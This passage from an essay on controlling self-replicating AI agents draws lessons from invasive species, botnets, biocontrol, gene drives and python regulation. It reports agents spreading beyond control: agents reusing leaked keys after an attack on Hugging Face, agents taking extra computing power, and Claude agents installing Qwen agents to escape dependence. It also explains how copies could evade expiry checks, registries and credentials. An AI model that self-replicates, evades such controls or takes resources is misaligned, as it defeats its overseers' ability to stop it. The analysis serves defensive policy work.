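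EPPO warns that eradication is more likely to fail when more agencies take part, a problem California also dealt with well. The Southern California Caulerpa Action Team included state and federal agencies, harbours, marinas and homeowners' associations. According to Dawson (2024), they agreed on common survey methods and a threshold for declaring success, and regulators adopted both.

The route by which the seaweed had arrived stayed open after it was eradicated. Dawson reports that a close relative, *Caulerpa prolifera*, was found in Newport Bay in 2021 and San Diego Bay in 2023. The aquarium trade is still the main source, and tests for traces of DNA in the water can't yet detect this species. California therefore has to go on searching for as long as people keep *Caulerpa* in tanks.

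### The price of delay

Managers often summarise these lessons with the invasion curve, an S-shaped graph of the area a species occupies over time. They can prevent the invasion before the curve begins, and they can still eradicate the species near the bottom, where the curve is almost flat. As the curve steepens they can only contain the species, and near the top they can only protect the places they value most. The curve is a fair summary, but it's easier to use in hindsight, because detection often comes late and people rarely know how far up the curve they are.

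*An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (Leung, Lodge and colleagues, 2002) concludes that a preventive measure is worth paying for if it costs no more than *E* × (*W*₀ − *W*₁). *E* is the amount by which the measure reduces the chance of invasion, *W*₀ is the total future welfare from a place without the invader, and *W*₁ is the welfare if the invader has just arrived.

They applied the rule to zebra mussels, which clog the water pipes of power plants. Of 95 lakes at risk in Michigan, 56% were still free of mussels after seven years, which implies a 0.7% chance of invasion each month. For a single lake with a power plant, they found that cutting this chance by a tenth would be worth up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year. A tenth of 0.7% is 0.07 percentage points, so these figures imply that an invasion would cost about $39 million. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000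 on all aquatic invaders in all US lakes.

The answer depends heavily on how far ahead people look. In a hypothetical lake that Leung and colleagues also modelled, prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but over five years the best policy was to spend nothing on prevention or control. An official who expects to be judged within five years therefore has little reason to act, even when action would clearly benefit the public.

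Most spending on managing invasive species comes after they have invaded. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) uses InvaCost, a database of the recorded costs of invasive species. Since 1960, these species have done $1,131 billion of damage, and people have spent at least $95.3 billion managing them. Only $2.8 billion of that was spent before an invasion, and $72.7 billion was spent afterwards. This 26-fold gap doesn't by itself prove that prevention deserves more money, since prevention may be cheap. North America and Oceania also account for 84% of the management costs, so the figures partly reflect which regions keep records.

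Cuthbert and colleagues found an average delay of 11 years between the first recorded damage from a species and the first recorded spending on managing it. They estimate that delays have cost the world about $1.2 trillion. That roughly equals all recorded damage and management spending since 1960, so their model implies that prompt action would have avoided almost all of it. This is hard to believe, because about half of eradication campaigns fail. But even a tenth of their estimate would exceed everything people have spent on management.

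Prevention and eradication work better together. Lee, Adams and Rossi simulated the arrival of zebra mussels in Florida's Lake Okeechobee. Without public action, the expected loss was $244 million over 20 years. Spending on both prevention and eradication gave a net gain of $189 million, more than spending on either alone.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose managers can contain a population forever at a cost of *K*, and that it will still do damage worth *D*. Both are present values, meaning that costs further in the future count for less. Alternatively, the managers can spend *E* on an attempt at eradication that succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempt fails, they have lost *E* and have to contain the population anyway. The expected cost of trying is therefore *E* + (1 − *p*)(*K* + *D*), and it is lower than the cost of containment when

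*E* < *p*(*K* + *D*)

The table applies this to two of the Californian size classes. The cost of an attempt is the average over all projects in the class, finished or not. The annual costs of containment and damage are invented. The present values assume a 5% discount rate, at which $1 a year forever is worth $20 today.

| | Under 0.1 hectares | 101–1,000 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt, *E* | $7,500 | $1.31 million |
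| Chance of success, *p* | 87% | 23% |
| Containment and damage per year (invented) | $2,000 | $150,000 |
| Present value, *K* + *D* | $40,000 | $3 million |
| Expected saving, *p*(*K* + *D*) | $35,000 | $690,000 |
| Better choice | Eradicate | Contain |

Eradicating the small patch is clearly worth attempting, because the expected saving is more than four times the cost. An attempt on the large infestation would cost almost twice the expected saving. But if the large infestation cost $1 million a year instead of $150,000, the expected saving would be about $4.6 million, and an attempt would be well worth its cost even with a 23% chance of success. Rejmánek and Pitcairn similarly argue that managers should try to eradicate, or at least greatly reduce, some infestations larger than 1,000 hectares if the weed is harmful enough.

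The calculation so far assumes that an eradicated species stays away. If it has a chance *h* of returning each year, a saving of $1 a year is worth only about 1/(0.05 + *h*) dollars today. At a 10% annual chance of return, the $40,000 saving from eradicating the small patch falls to about $13,000. Eradication still pays at that rate, but stops paying when the chance of return exceeds about 18% a year, or roughly once every five and a half years.

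When a weed keeps returning, the New Zealand Department of Conservation may aim for "zero density" instead of eradication. Staff keep the area free of the weed by continually searching it and removing whatever they find. This is a form of containment because the work never ends, even though the area may look on any given day as if the weed has been eradicated.

Containment can achieve a great deal even when the population survives. Witchweed, a parasite of crops, once infested 20,000 square kilometres of North and South Carolina. According to Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 45 years of work reduced it to 28 square kilometres of very light infestation, at a cost of more than $250 million. On a smaller scale, power plants poison the zebra mussels in their own pipes because nobody can remove them from a whole lake. Leung and colleagues modelled one power plant and found that the best schedule was one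 treatment a year, in September, at $1.6 million per treatment.

Slowing a species' spread is also worthwhile because it postpones the damage. At a 5% discount rate, delaying a $10 million loss by ten years is worth about $3.9 million today. *The value of looking ahead* found that managers of the mountain pine beetle in North America slow it more in the long run if they plan for future spread than if they react to each outbreak, though they might not see the benefit at first. The weakness of containment is that it requires what Rejmánek and Pitcairn call "an infinite financial commitment", and a government can cancel the budget long before the benefit becomes visible.

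### How long worms and botnets last

Past outbreaks of computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show what happens after defenders win. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Each day the worm used a formula to generate 250 web addresses, which infected machines checked for instructions. Defenders worked out the formula and took over the addresses, so most of the machines began contacting the defenders instead of the worm's creators.

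Conficker's creators soon abandoned their botnet, but Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. In the median country, the number of infected machines had fallen by 37% a year from its peak. At that rate, infections halve in about 18 months and take 15 years to fall to a thousandth.

Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had national centres to help people clean their computers with countries that did not, and found no visible effect on the speed of clean-up. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. This was short-sighted, because a machine with one old infection is often vulnerable to others. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records, although shared and changing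 addresses may inflate that figure.

Mozi, a worm that infects routers and other household devices, has survived an attempt to destroy it. In late 2023 an unknown party sent infected devices an update that removed Mozi and took its place. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still reported about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The studies used different methods, so the drop since 2022 may not be real.

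Each device infected with the Mozi worm carries a copy and passes it on, so there is no central server to shut down. Infected devices still spread it through the same old flaws even though nobody maintains it, so Mozi seems to have established itself in the ecological sense. It has survived on devices whose owners never update them, despite being far simpler than an AI agent and unable to find new flaws itself.

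Conficker became fairly harmless because it depended on instructions from its creators, which defenders could block. Cutting off an agent that relies on a hosted model would have a similar effect, but an agent with its own copy of a model needs no outside instructions. Defenders would have to find and remove the copies themselves, which went slowly with Conficker.

### Which agents could defenders remove?

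Defenders have several ways to act against a population of agents, and each misses some of them.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking keys and accounts | Agents that use a hosted model or somebody else's access | Agents that run their own model, and any keys the defenders overlooked |
| Closing servers, with the computing provider's help | Agents on that provider's machines | Agents with other providers or on hijacked devices |
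| Patching vulnerable machines | New break-ins through known flaws | Copies that are already inside |
| Removing a model from public download sites | New downloads from those sites | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

Data centres are the closest equivalent to greenhouses, because one company owns all the machines, keeps records of who uses them, and loses money if an intruder occupies its chips. Eradication is easiest when the agent is inside the company that developed it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, on METR's 2026 study of unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, explains that an agent there might take extra computing power because companies train their models to solve problems aggressively, by whatever means are available.

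Even there, switching off the agents that staff know about is not enough for eradication. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI at first missed one version of the model, and other agents reused keys left over from the attack. Staff would therefore have to revoke every key the agents could have seen and then keep looking for agents still running, much as Californian officials wait three years before declaring a weed eradicated.

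Household devices are more like open country. Their owners seldom know about an infection and have little reason to pay for its removal. Replacing all 2 million devices in a network the size of Kimwolf, at the $55 that Anthropic's researchers paid for each TV box, would cost $110 million. If replacement were certain to work and the agents never returned, it would be worth the cost if they would otherwise do more than $5.5 million of harm a year. That is a low threshold for a criminal network of this size. But if the agents had a 50% chance of returning each year, the harm would have to exceed $60 million a year.

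For agents built on an open-weight model, the chance of return matters most. Thousands of people may hold copies of the weights, most of them for legitimate reasons, and stored files don't age and are hard to detect. The weights are like seeds that stay viable forever. Users of a popular open model would also oppose any attempt to remove it, as growers of a widely cultivated plant would. Defenders might stop every running copy of an agent, but they could then hope at most to keep it at zero density by continually searching for new ones.

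Stolen weights are an intermediate case. If a company discovers the theft while a single thief holds the only stolen copy, it may be able to recover that copy, though it is hard to prove that the thief made no others. Once the weights are public, the situation is the same as for an open model.

Defenders would also have to work much faster than they did against Conficker. If agents double every ten days, the illustrative rate used for detection delays, defenders must remove about 6.7% of the copies every day to keep the number level. That is about fifty times the rate of Conficker's decline, which was 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day. People cleaned their machines faster than that decline suggests, because some machines were reinfected. They also didn't treat the disabled worm as an emergency. If defenders reduced 10,000 such agents to 100 and then stopped, the population would return to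 10,000 in 66 days.

If defenders can't remove copies of an agent quickly enough, they can reduce the number of machines it can use. Myers describes in *Eradication revisited* how California got rid of a parasitic worm that arrived on South African abalone. People removed so many of the shellfish it lived on, including healthy ones, that the parasite could no longer sustain itself. Patching machines has a similar effect and doesn't require destroying them.

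The share of machines that defenders need to patch depends on how well the agents spread. Suppose each agent starts *R* successors on average before somebody stops it, and patches protect a share *s* of the machines it might use. The average falls to *R*(1 − *s*), so the population shrinks when *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. Defenders therefore need to patch more than a third of the machines if *R* is 1.5, and more than three quarters if *R* is 4.

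By January 2009 about two thirds of Windows machines had the patch against Conficker, but the worm was still spreading rapidly, partly because it could also get in through USB drives and weak passwords. An AI agent could also keep searching until it found an unpatched machine, so the formula probably underestimates how many machines defenders would need to patch. Shortening the life of each copy also lowers *R*, which reduces the share of machines that need patching. If stopping copies in half the time cut *R* from 4 to 2, the required share would drop from three quarters to half.

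## What conditions are set when organisms are released on purpose?

Removing a self-propagating agent from other people's machines is slow and often incomplete, so a developer's best chance to control one comes before release. Biologists have long faced this problem with organisms that are useful only if they spread. Testing before release has a good record for insects released to eat weeds. Rules that depend on finding whoever released the organism afterwards have worked badly, as Florida's pythons show.

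### Admitted unless listed, or refused until assessed

Countries either admit new species by default unless they are listed as harmful, or keep them out until they have been assessed. In the United States, the Lacey Act lets the federal government list animals as injurious and bar their import without a permit. A species that isn't on the list can usually come in. The EU also keeps a list of invasive species, which nobody may import, sell, breed or release without special permission. In New Zealand, the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996 keeps a new organism out until the regulator has weighed its likely benefits against its likely harm. Australia treats new plants in much the same way.

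The two defaults differ only over species that nobody has assessed, so the choice between them affects more species when officials have assessed fewer. Suppose importers want 1,000 species, of which 20 would become pests, and officials have assessed 100, including two of the pests. If officials exclude only species they know to be harmful, the 900 unassessed species come in, including 18 pests. If they admit only species they know to be safe, all 900 stay out, including 882 harmless ones.

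Refusing a harmless species does some harm, but a country can admit it the next year, whereas it may never get rid of a pest. Refusing by default also gives the importer a reason to pay for evidence. If species are admitted by default, the government has to collect the evidence, often after people have begun to keep and sell them. When Florida's wildlife commission voted in 2021 to restrict 16 types of high-risk reptile, it had received more than 1,400 written comments and 5,500 surveys, according to Stone and Stone.

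The Burmese python was one of the 16, and its history shows how long it can take to list a species. *Burmese pythons in Florida*, by Guzy, Falk and colleagues, reports that somebody collected a dead one from a road beside Everglades National Park in 1979 and that researchers recognised a breeding population in 2000. Florida began to require a licence to own one in 2008. The federal import ban followed in 2012, 12 years after researchers recognised the population. By then American breeders hardly needed imports, since the country had already exported 591 Burmese pythons and imported 139 in 1993.

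### Insects released to eat weeds

In classical biological control, people release a weed's natural enemies, usually insects, in a country the weed has invaded. The aim is to avoid having to spray indefinitely, so the insects have to multiply and spread by themselves, which also means that nobody can recall them.

Researchers collect the insects where the weed is native and rear them in quarantine, partly to make sure no parasites or other species came with them. They then test the insect's host range, the set of plants it can live on. In a no-choice test, the insect gets only one plant species. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* (Stutz, De Clerck-Floate and colleagues, 2021) reports that a moth proposed for use against oxeye daisy could develop on 11 of 74 plant species under these conditions.

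The moth would probably attack fewer than 11 plants in the field, where an insect must first find a plant and choose it over others. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* notes that laboratory tests often raise false alarms for this reason. Some candidates pass with little doubt. *The Host Range and Risk Assessment of the Stem-Boring Weevil, Listronotus setosipennis* reports that a weevil that feeds on parthenium, a weed in the daisy family, was approved after tests on 68 other plants in Australia, 38 in South Africa and 31 in Ethiopia.

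Nobody tested whether the cane toad had a narrow diet before releasing it in Australia. It would have failed, because it eats almost any small animal it can swallow. The insects that New Zealand released against ragwort, a poisonous pasture weed, have much narrower diets. Scoop's *Introduced insects not such a pest* calls them one of two key successes there and reports long-term recovery of ecosystems over large areas.

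The 0.8% rate of serious unintended harm from weed-control agents is based on four of the 512 agents in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2%. The 512 also include agents that died out after release. If 61% of them established, as in the earlier records used for the tens rule, the rate among survivors would be about 1.3%.

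Researchers in New Zealand systematically surveyed 33 biocontrol agents and found that eight (24%) attacked plants other than their targets, about three times the worldwide figure of 8.4%. None of the eight did serious damage, which suggests that the worldwide figure misses many minor effects but few serious ones.

The worst cases arose because people chose to protect some species and not others. Tests correctly showed that a thistle weevil was safe for crops, but in the 1960s ranchers' interests came first and few people worried about wild thistles. The weevil was released in North America in 1969 and went on to reduce a native thistle species. In the 1950s, people released the cactus moth on Caribbean islands where they regarded the native cacti as weeds. It later reached Florida, which had no say in the release, and may drive one cactus species to extinction there. Anyone who publishes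 an AI model's weights likewise imposes a risk on every other country without giving it a say.

The benefits are less certain than the safety record. Only 34% of the insects that New Zealand introduced against weeds have worked, according to Scoop. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers. Fewer than 3% of them had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and also found a measurable effect. Under the code of practice that iBiocontrol publishes, practitioners should stop releasing agents that don't work, because even an ineffective insect carries some risk. They should also monitor other plants after release. *Successes We May Not Have Had* proposes making monitoring a condition of the permit.

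A useful equivalent of the no-choice test for AI agents would be to give an agent a task that it can't complete by legitimate means and see what it does. OpenAI did this by mistake with the impossible tasks that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Such a test is harder to pass than one in which the agent can succeed honestly. But an agent, unlike an insect, may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

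### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a population. An ordinary gene on only one chromosome of a pair passes to half of an animal's offspring. In a common type of drive, the inserted gene produces an enzyme that cuts the other chromosome at the matching point, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive. A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it, provided the harm isn't too great.

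If the copying always works and the drive does no harm, a chromosome without the drive can come only from a parent with two such chromosomes. If *q* is the share of chromosomes with the drive, the share without it falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)² in each generation. The table compares this with an ordinary gene and with a self-limiting one, which kills any daughter that inherits it but leaves sons unharmed. The figures for the self-limiting gene are for males.

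| Generation | Gene drive | Ordinary harmless gene | Self-limiting gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 15% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 92% | 1% | 0.004% |

The self-limiting gene becomes half as common each generation because a male passes it to half of his offspring and only the sons survive to pass it on. To suppress a population, the operator has to keep releasing males. This costs money, but it also means the operator can end the programme by stopping the releases. The biotechnology company Oxitec began releasing these mosquitoes in the Florida Keys in 2021. A self-sustaining drive needs only one release, which is its main attraction for poor countries with malaria. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used such a drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations.

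For genetically modified mosquitoes, the World Health Organization recommends moving from the laboratory to confined trials, then to staged open releases, and then to monitoring in regular use. Each phase has to go well before the next begins. This works for self-limiting designs, because an escape from an early phase dies out. With a self-sustaining drive, a few animals that escape from a confined trial could start the open release by themselves. Making the escape smaller doesn't help much. If the drive starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it reaches 92% only about seven generations later, which for a mosquito may be less than a year. (A very small escape may still die out by bad luck.)

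Developers therefore have good reason to begin with animals that can't spread the genetic change. In 2019, the research consortium Target Malaria released sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, as a first step towards releasing mosquitoes with one. The government stopped the project in August 2025, and could do so easily because nothing self-sustaining was in the wild.

Some drives fall between the two extremes because they spread only when their carriers make up a large enough share of the population. A few strays in a neighbouring country would therefore die out, and people could reverse the release by adding enough ordinary animals. Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents has a similar threshold. The builder of a drive can choose its threshold in advance and test it in cages, but nobody yet knows how to build one into an agent.

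### Florida's pythons and the missing defendant

Stone and Stone use the pythons as a model for regulating what they call abandoned AI. They mean machines such as driverless taxis, delivery robots and drones that go on working after their last owner has disclaimed them or lost control. They finished the article in September 2025, and one of them is general counsel to an AI security company, so he has a professional interest in the subject. They offer a list of measures for lawmakers to consider:

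- licences for inventors, manufacturers ("breeders"), importers and owners, and for each type of machine
- a tag on every risky machine, with periodic proof that the owner still controls it
- criminal penalties for releasing one
- kill switches, and parts that wear out so that the machine eventually stops
- insurance, or a bond that pays people whom the machine harms
- a bounty for capturing abandoned machines, which licence fees would fund in advance

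The most original of these conditions is proof of control. A regulator would ask the owner to give the machine an instruction, and could treat the machine as abandoned if it didn't carry out the instruction in time. A software agent could take the same test every hour at almost no cost. However, the test would not detect copies running elsewhere if the agent being tested still obeyed.

Compensation ranks last in the python case because there is nobody to sue. Guzy and colleagues think the population most likely came from a small number of pets that owners released or lost before 1985. They cite modelling in which a population founded after 1990 would have needed 100 to 1,000 founders, or unrealistically high survival among the young. This is evidence against the popular story that Hurricane Andrew destroyed a breeding facility in 1992 and set the snakes free. A second introduction may have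 occurred in the south-west, where some wild pythons have a maze-like pattern that breeders introduced to the pet trade in 1989.

A court would need to identify an owner from four decades ago, connect that owner's snake to a particular loss, and divide the blame among several releasers. Even a successful claim would recover little, since no pet owner could pay for the damage to the Everglades. Criminal penalties have the same weakness. If an owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught and the fine is $10,000, the expected fine for dumping a snake is $10. Giving owners an easy legal way to give up their animals probably does more good, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists this as a critical measure.

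Under the programme Stone and Stone describe, Florida now pays approved hunters an hourly wage, $50 or more for each python longer than four feet, and $200 for an active nest. According to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *FWC announces results of the 2026 Florida Python Challenge* (2026), contractors have removed more than 19,000 pythons since 2017, and people have removed almost 28,000 in total since 2000. In the state's annual contest in 2026, 907 entrants caught 280 pythons in ten days, and three of them caught 166. A female can lay 50 to 100 eggs, so three to six females can lay about 280 eggs, as many as the pythons caught in the contest.

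Nobody knows whether all this has reduced the python population, because Guzy and colleagues found no reliable estimate of its size. Contractors remove about 2,000 snakes a year, which would be 20% of a population of 10,000 but only 0.4% of a population of 500,000. Removing some snakes also leaves more food for the rest. Guzy and colleagues cite a smallmouth bass population that grew even though more than 50,000 fish were removed over seven years. According to the U.S. Geological Survey, eradicating the pythons across southern Florida is impossible with existing tools. Researchers are looking instead at genetic methods, which may eventually involve another deliberate release to help control the pythons.

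Setting money aside before release is still a good idea, but how it is collected matters. Suppose one machine in 10,000 escapes and costs $1 million to track down. Requiring a $1 million bond on each machine would put most companies out of business. A shared fund would need only $100 per machine, but careful owners would pay as much as careless ones. Stone and Stone suggest refunding some or all of the fee to owners who dispose of their machines properly, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

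Paying a bounty for each copy of a software agent would be a mistake, because it would reward people for making more copies. Breeding a python for the reward takes years, but copying an agent takes minutes. Florida limits the problem by paying only python hunters it has approved. For agents, it would be safer to pay for finding an unknown lineage, or the flaw it uses to spread, and to pay only once for each.

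### Conditions a developer could attach to an agent

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) suggests that physical robots able to reproduce and evolve be allowed to reproduce only in a few centres, where people could limit the number of new robots each day, test each one before it leaves, and shut the process down. This is plausible for robots because they need factories. Software needs only a computer, so a developer can be the sole source of new agents only if it alone holds the model and creates every instance. It loses that control if it publishes the weights or gives a hosted agent a cloud account on which the agent can start an open model.

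Eiben and colleagues mention that control could also fail if people grow fond of the robots and let them reproduce or refuse to switch them off. The online communities that passed around an AI persona before April 2026 suggest the worry was reasonable.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that ties each AI agent to an identifiable legal person. Their definition of an agent includes copies that an agent makes of itself. They want organisations to deal only with registered agents. Rana and Singh's revocable signatures would serve a similar purpose.

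Tagging a python doesn't identify its offspring, which hatch without tags. A copied agent, however, may inherit its parent's credentials, leaving two agents with one registration. The registry would have to detect the same credentials in two places, or issue credentials that work on only one machine. Agents that never register are harder to deal with. Registration limits them only if banks, cloud companies and websites refuse to serve them, and an agent running on hijacked television boxes may need none of these services. Blycha and colleagues themselves warn that unregistered agents that can self-replicate could contribute to broad economic instability.

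**Expiry dates.** Stone and Stone propose building some machines from materials that degrade, so that they "die" of natural causes. Software doesn't degrade in this way, but a developer could set an agent's keys, or its permission to run, to expire after a certain time.

Limiting each agent's lifespan isn't enough to end the population, however. Python populations persist because the snakes breed before they die. If an agent starts a successor every ten days on average and stops after 30 days, it leaves about three successors, and the population grows. For the population to shrink, the lifespan would have to be under ten days. It would be better to give the whole lineage one end date that every copy inherits, so that they all stop on that day however many there are. A limit on the total number of descendants could also work, if each copy had to share its parent's remaining allowance.

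All these limits depend on something the agent can't alter. A company can enforce an end date on its own servers by refusing further requests. If the check is in downloaded software, a user can delete it, and so could an agent that rewrites its own code.

Eiben and colleagues also suggest making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Geneticists have built bacteria that can't grow without an artificial amino acid. For an AI agent, the obvious ingredient is the model itself, which the operator can keep on its own machines.

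The dependence no longer limits an agent that can find a substitute. In Palisade's tests, Claude agents that depended on Anthropic installed Qwen agents that did not. An open model good enough to continue the work makes this condition much weaker, and open models keep improving. The operator might control something harder to replace, such as access to a customer's accounts, but the agent needs that access to do its job and can multiply without it.

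The control may work better on separate hardware, because an agent can't easily edit a control on a machine it doesn't run on. Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA launched a system in September 2026 that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. But the system covers only computers whose owners install it, and an agent that spreads by breaking into computers would look for computers without it.

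Each of these conditions is strongest for a hosted agent and weakest for one that anyone can download. For hosted agents, a developer would do best to combine a shared end date with credentials that work on only one machine, since an agent would then have to defeat both. For downloadable agents, the conditions are more like advice, which careful users will follow and others can ignore.

### What the law restricts

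None of the main AI laws in force in Europe and the United States by December 2026 bans releasing an agent specifically because it can copy itself. Governments are passing AI laws quickly, so a narrower rule may exist somewhere. But Blycha and colleagues judge that the law leaves the risks from agents working across organisations largely unmanaged.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, and companies that provide the most powerful models must assess and reduce such risks. But the Act doesn't list releasing a self-replicating agent as a banned practice, and the duties for powerful models probably don't apply to one as small as the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's chain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to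 publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get permission first, so a new agent is treated roughly like an unlisted reptile entering the United States.

Ordinary law covers some of the ways an agent might spread. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries, and so is paying for servers with stolen money. But these offences usually require intent, so they are hard to apply when an agent breaks in and no person meant it to.

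Civil claims are more likely to succeed than they were against the python owners, at least when the agent's model stays with its developer. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. California could identify a defendant because OpenAI traced the agents to its own computers.

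An agent built on an open model could leave investigators no such trail. They would know who published the weights but perhaps not who added the tools, wrote the instructions and started the first copy. If that person rented the servers honestly, telling the agent to multiply may not have been illegal until one of the copies did something illegal.

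## Where does the comparison with invasive species fail?

AI agents differ from plants and animals in ways that affect how they can be controlled. They can plan, pass skills directly to one another, and reach a machine on another continent as easily as one next door. They also need scarce hardware that somebody owns, which gives defenders a means of control they don't have over weeds. Since April 2026, researchers have been debating the broader question of whether AI could soon evolve outside human control.

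### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" settings, where people choose the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment.

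In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses some of the examples given by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Tierra is a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive, and such systems have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but their chance of producing more agents depends mainly on coding tests that people chose. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine is still plain breeding.

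*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises two reasons three researchers give for expecting human control of AI reproduction to fail. First, any imperfect control favours whatever can get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Second, farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect who controlled the breeding, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does affect control. The researchers conclude that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

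This is stricter than invasion biology would suggest. If each escaped agent starts an average of 0.5 successors, its line produces one further agent on average before dying out. If the average is 0.9 successors, the line produces nine. Neither line establishes a population, but each extra agent is another chance for a change that pushes the average above one. A leak is therefore tolerable if escaped agents average well below one successor, and much less tolerable if they average close to one.

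The comparison with invasive species probably came from the press. A TechRadar headline puts it in quotation marks, but the quoted phrase does not appear in the article, the paper's abstract, the institute's statement or the passages Boudry quotes. The institute's own comparison is with bacteria and pests that become resistant to the chemicals people use against them.

### Is AI domesticated?

Boudry had already set out the opposing view with another philosopher, Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, which defines domestication as human control of reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Selection under human control can produce docility, as it has in many dogs. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would pose a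 grave danger if it went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody controls breeding centrally once a model's weights are public. Users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify it, and some want it to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and their different tastes made it less likely that all varieties would develop the same way. He adds that chess programs now far outplay people and are no harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

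A version of this essay appeared in *Quillette* as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and *PNAS* published a shorter one as a commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also say that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Deception could give AI leverage over people and, through them, the means to replicate. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests.

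Boudry continued the argument online in *What Does AI Want?*, where he objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a new technology but not the benefits lost by delaying it. One of his examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID caused far more clots. He accepts that people may need to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia. He also thinks language models only appear to deceive, since their survival doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

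Boudry is right that the evidence for an ecosystem is thin. Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's tests as "unauthorized self-copying", but Palisade had told its agents to copy themselves. The few Fudan agents that copied themselves unprompted already had access to the second device.

However, Boudry mostly explains why AI is unlikely to evolve selfish drives, and Palisade's chain showed that agents can spread without them. Domestication also doesn't reliably prevent escape. Most introduced plants that grow wild in Australia were imported for gardens or farms. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but many return anyway.

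The argument about many breeders has a similar weakness. Having many breeders with varied aims may make the typical agent less worrying, but it also means more attempts. If 10,000 people modify an open model, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an agent that can sustain a population, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to each side. The researchers gave 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, they paid for each token they wrote but nothing for mistakes, and accuracy fell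 from 37% to 10%. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers replaced agents at random, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the drop.

Nobody had asked for wrong answers, but the agents that saved money by writing less also reasoned less, and accuracy fell. This took only about 50 replacements per run, while Boudry expects selfishness to need thousands of generations. Wrong arithmetic is very different from a drive for dominance, though, and anyone who checked the answers would have noticed it. People breeding AI agents can therefore get bad results quickly, even if the agents never go feral.

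The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild and expects some to escape eventually. The sides disagree mainly about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. Rana and Singh point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone says how to measure it.

Boudry's argument that the damage would be limited is weaker than his argument about timing. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that arms races seldom end in permanent victory, but these precedents come largely from species that have long lived together. Introduced organisms often meet species with no defences against them, as the chytrid fungus did when it reached new populations of amphibians. AI agents might likewise meet systems with no defences against them when they reach unfamiliar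 networks.

### What makes agents harder to manage

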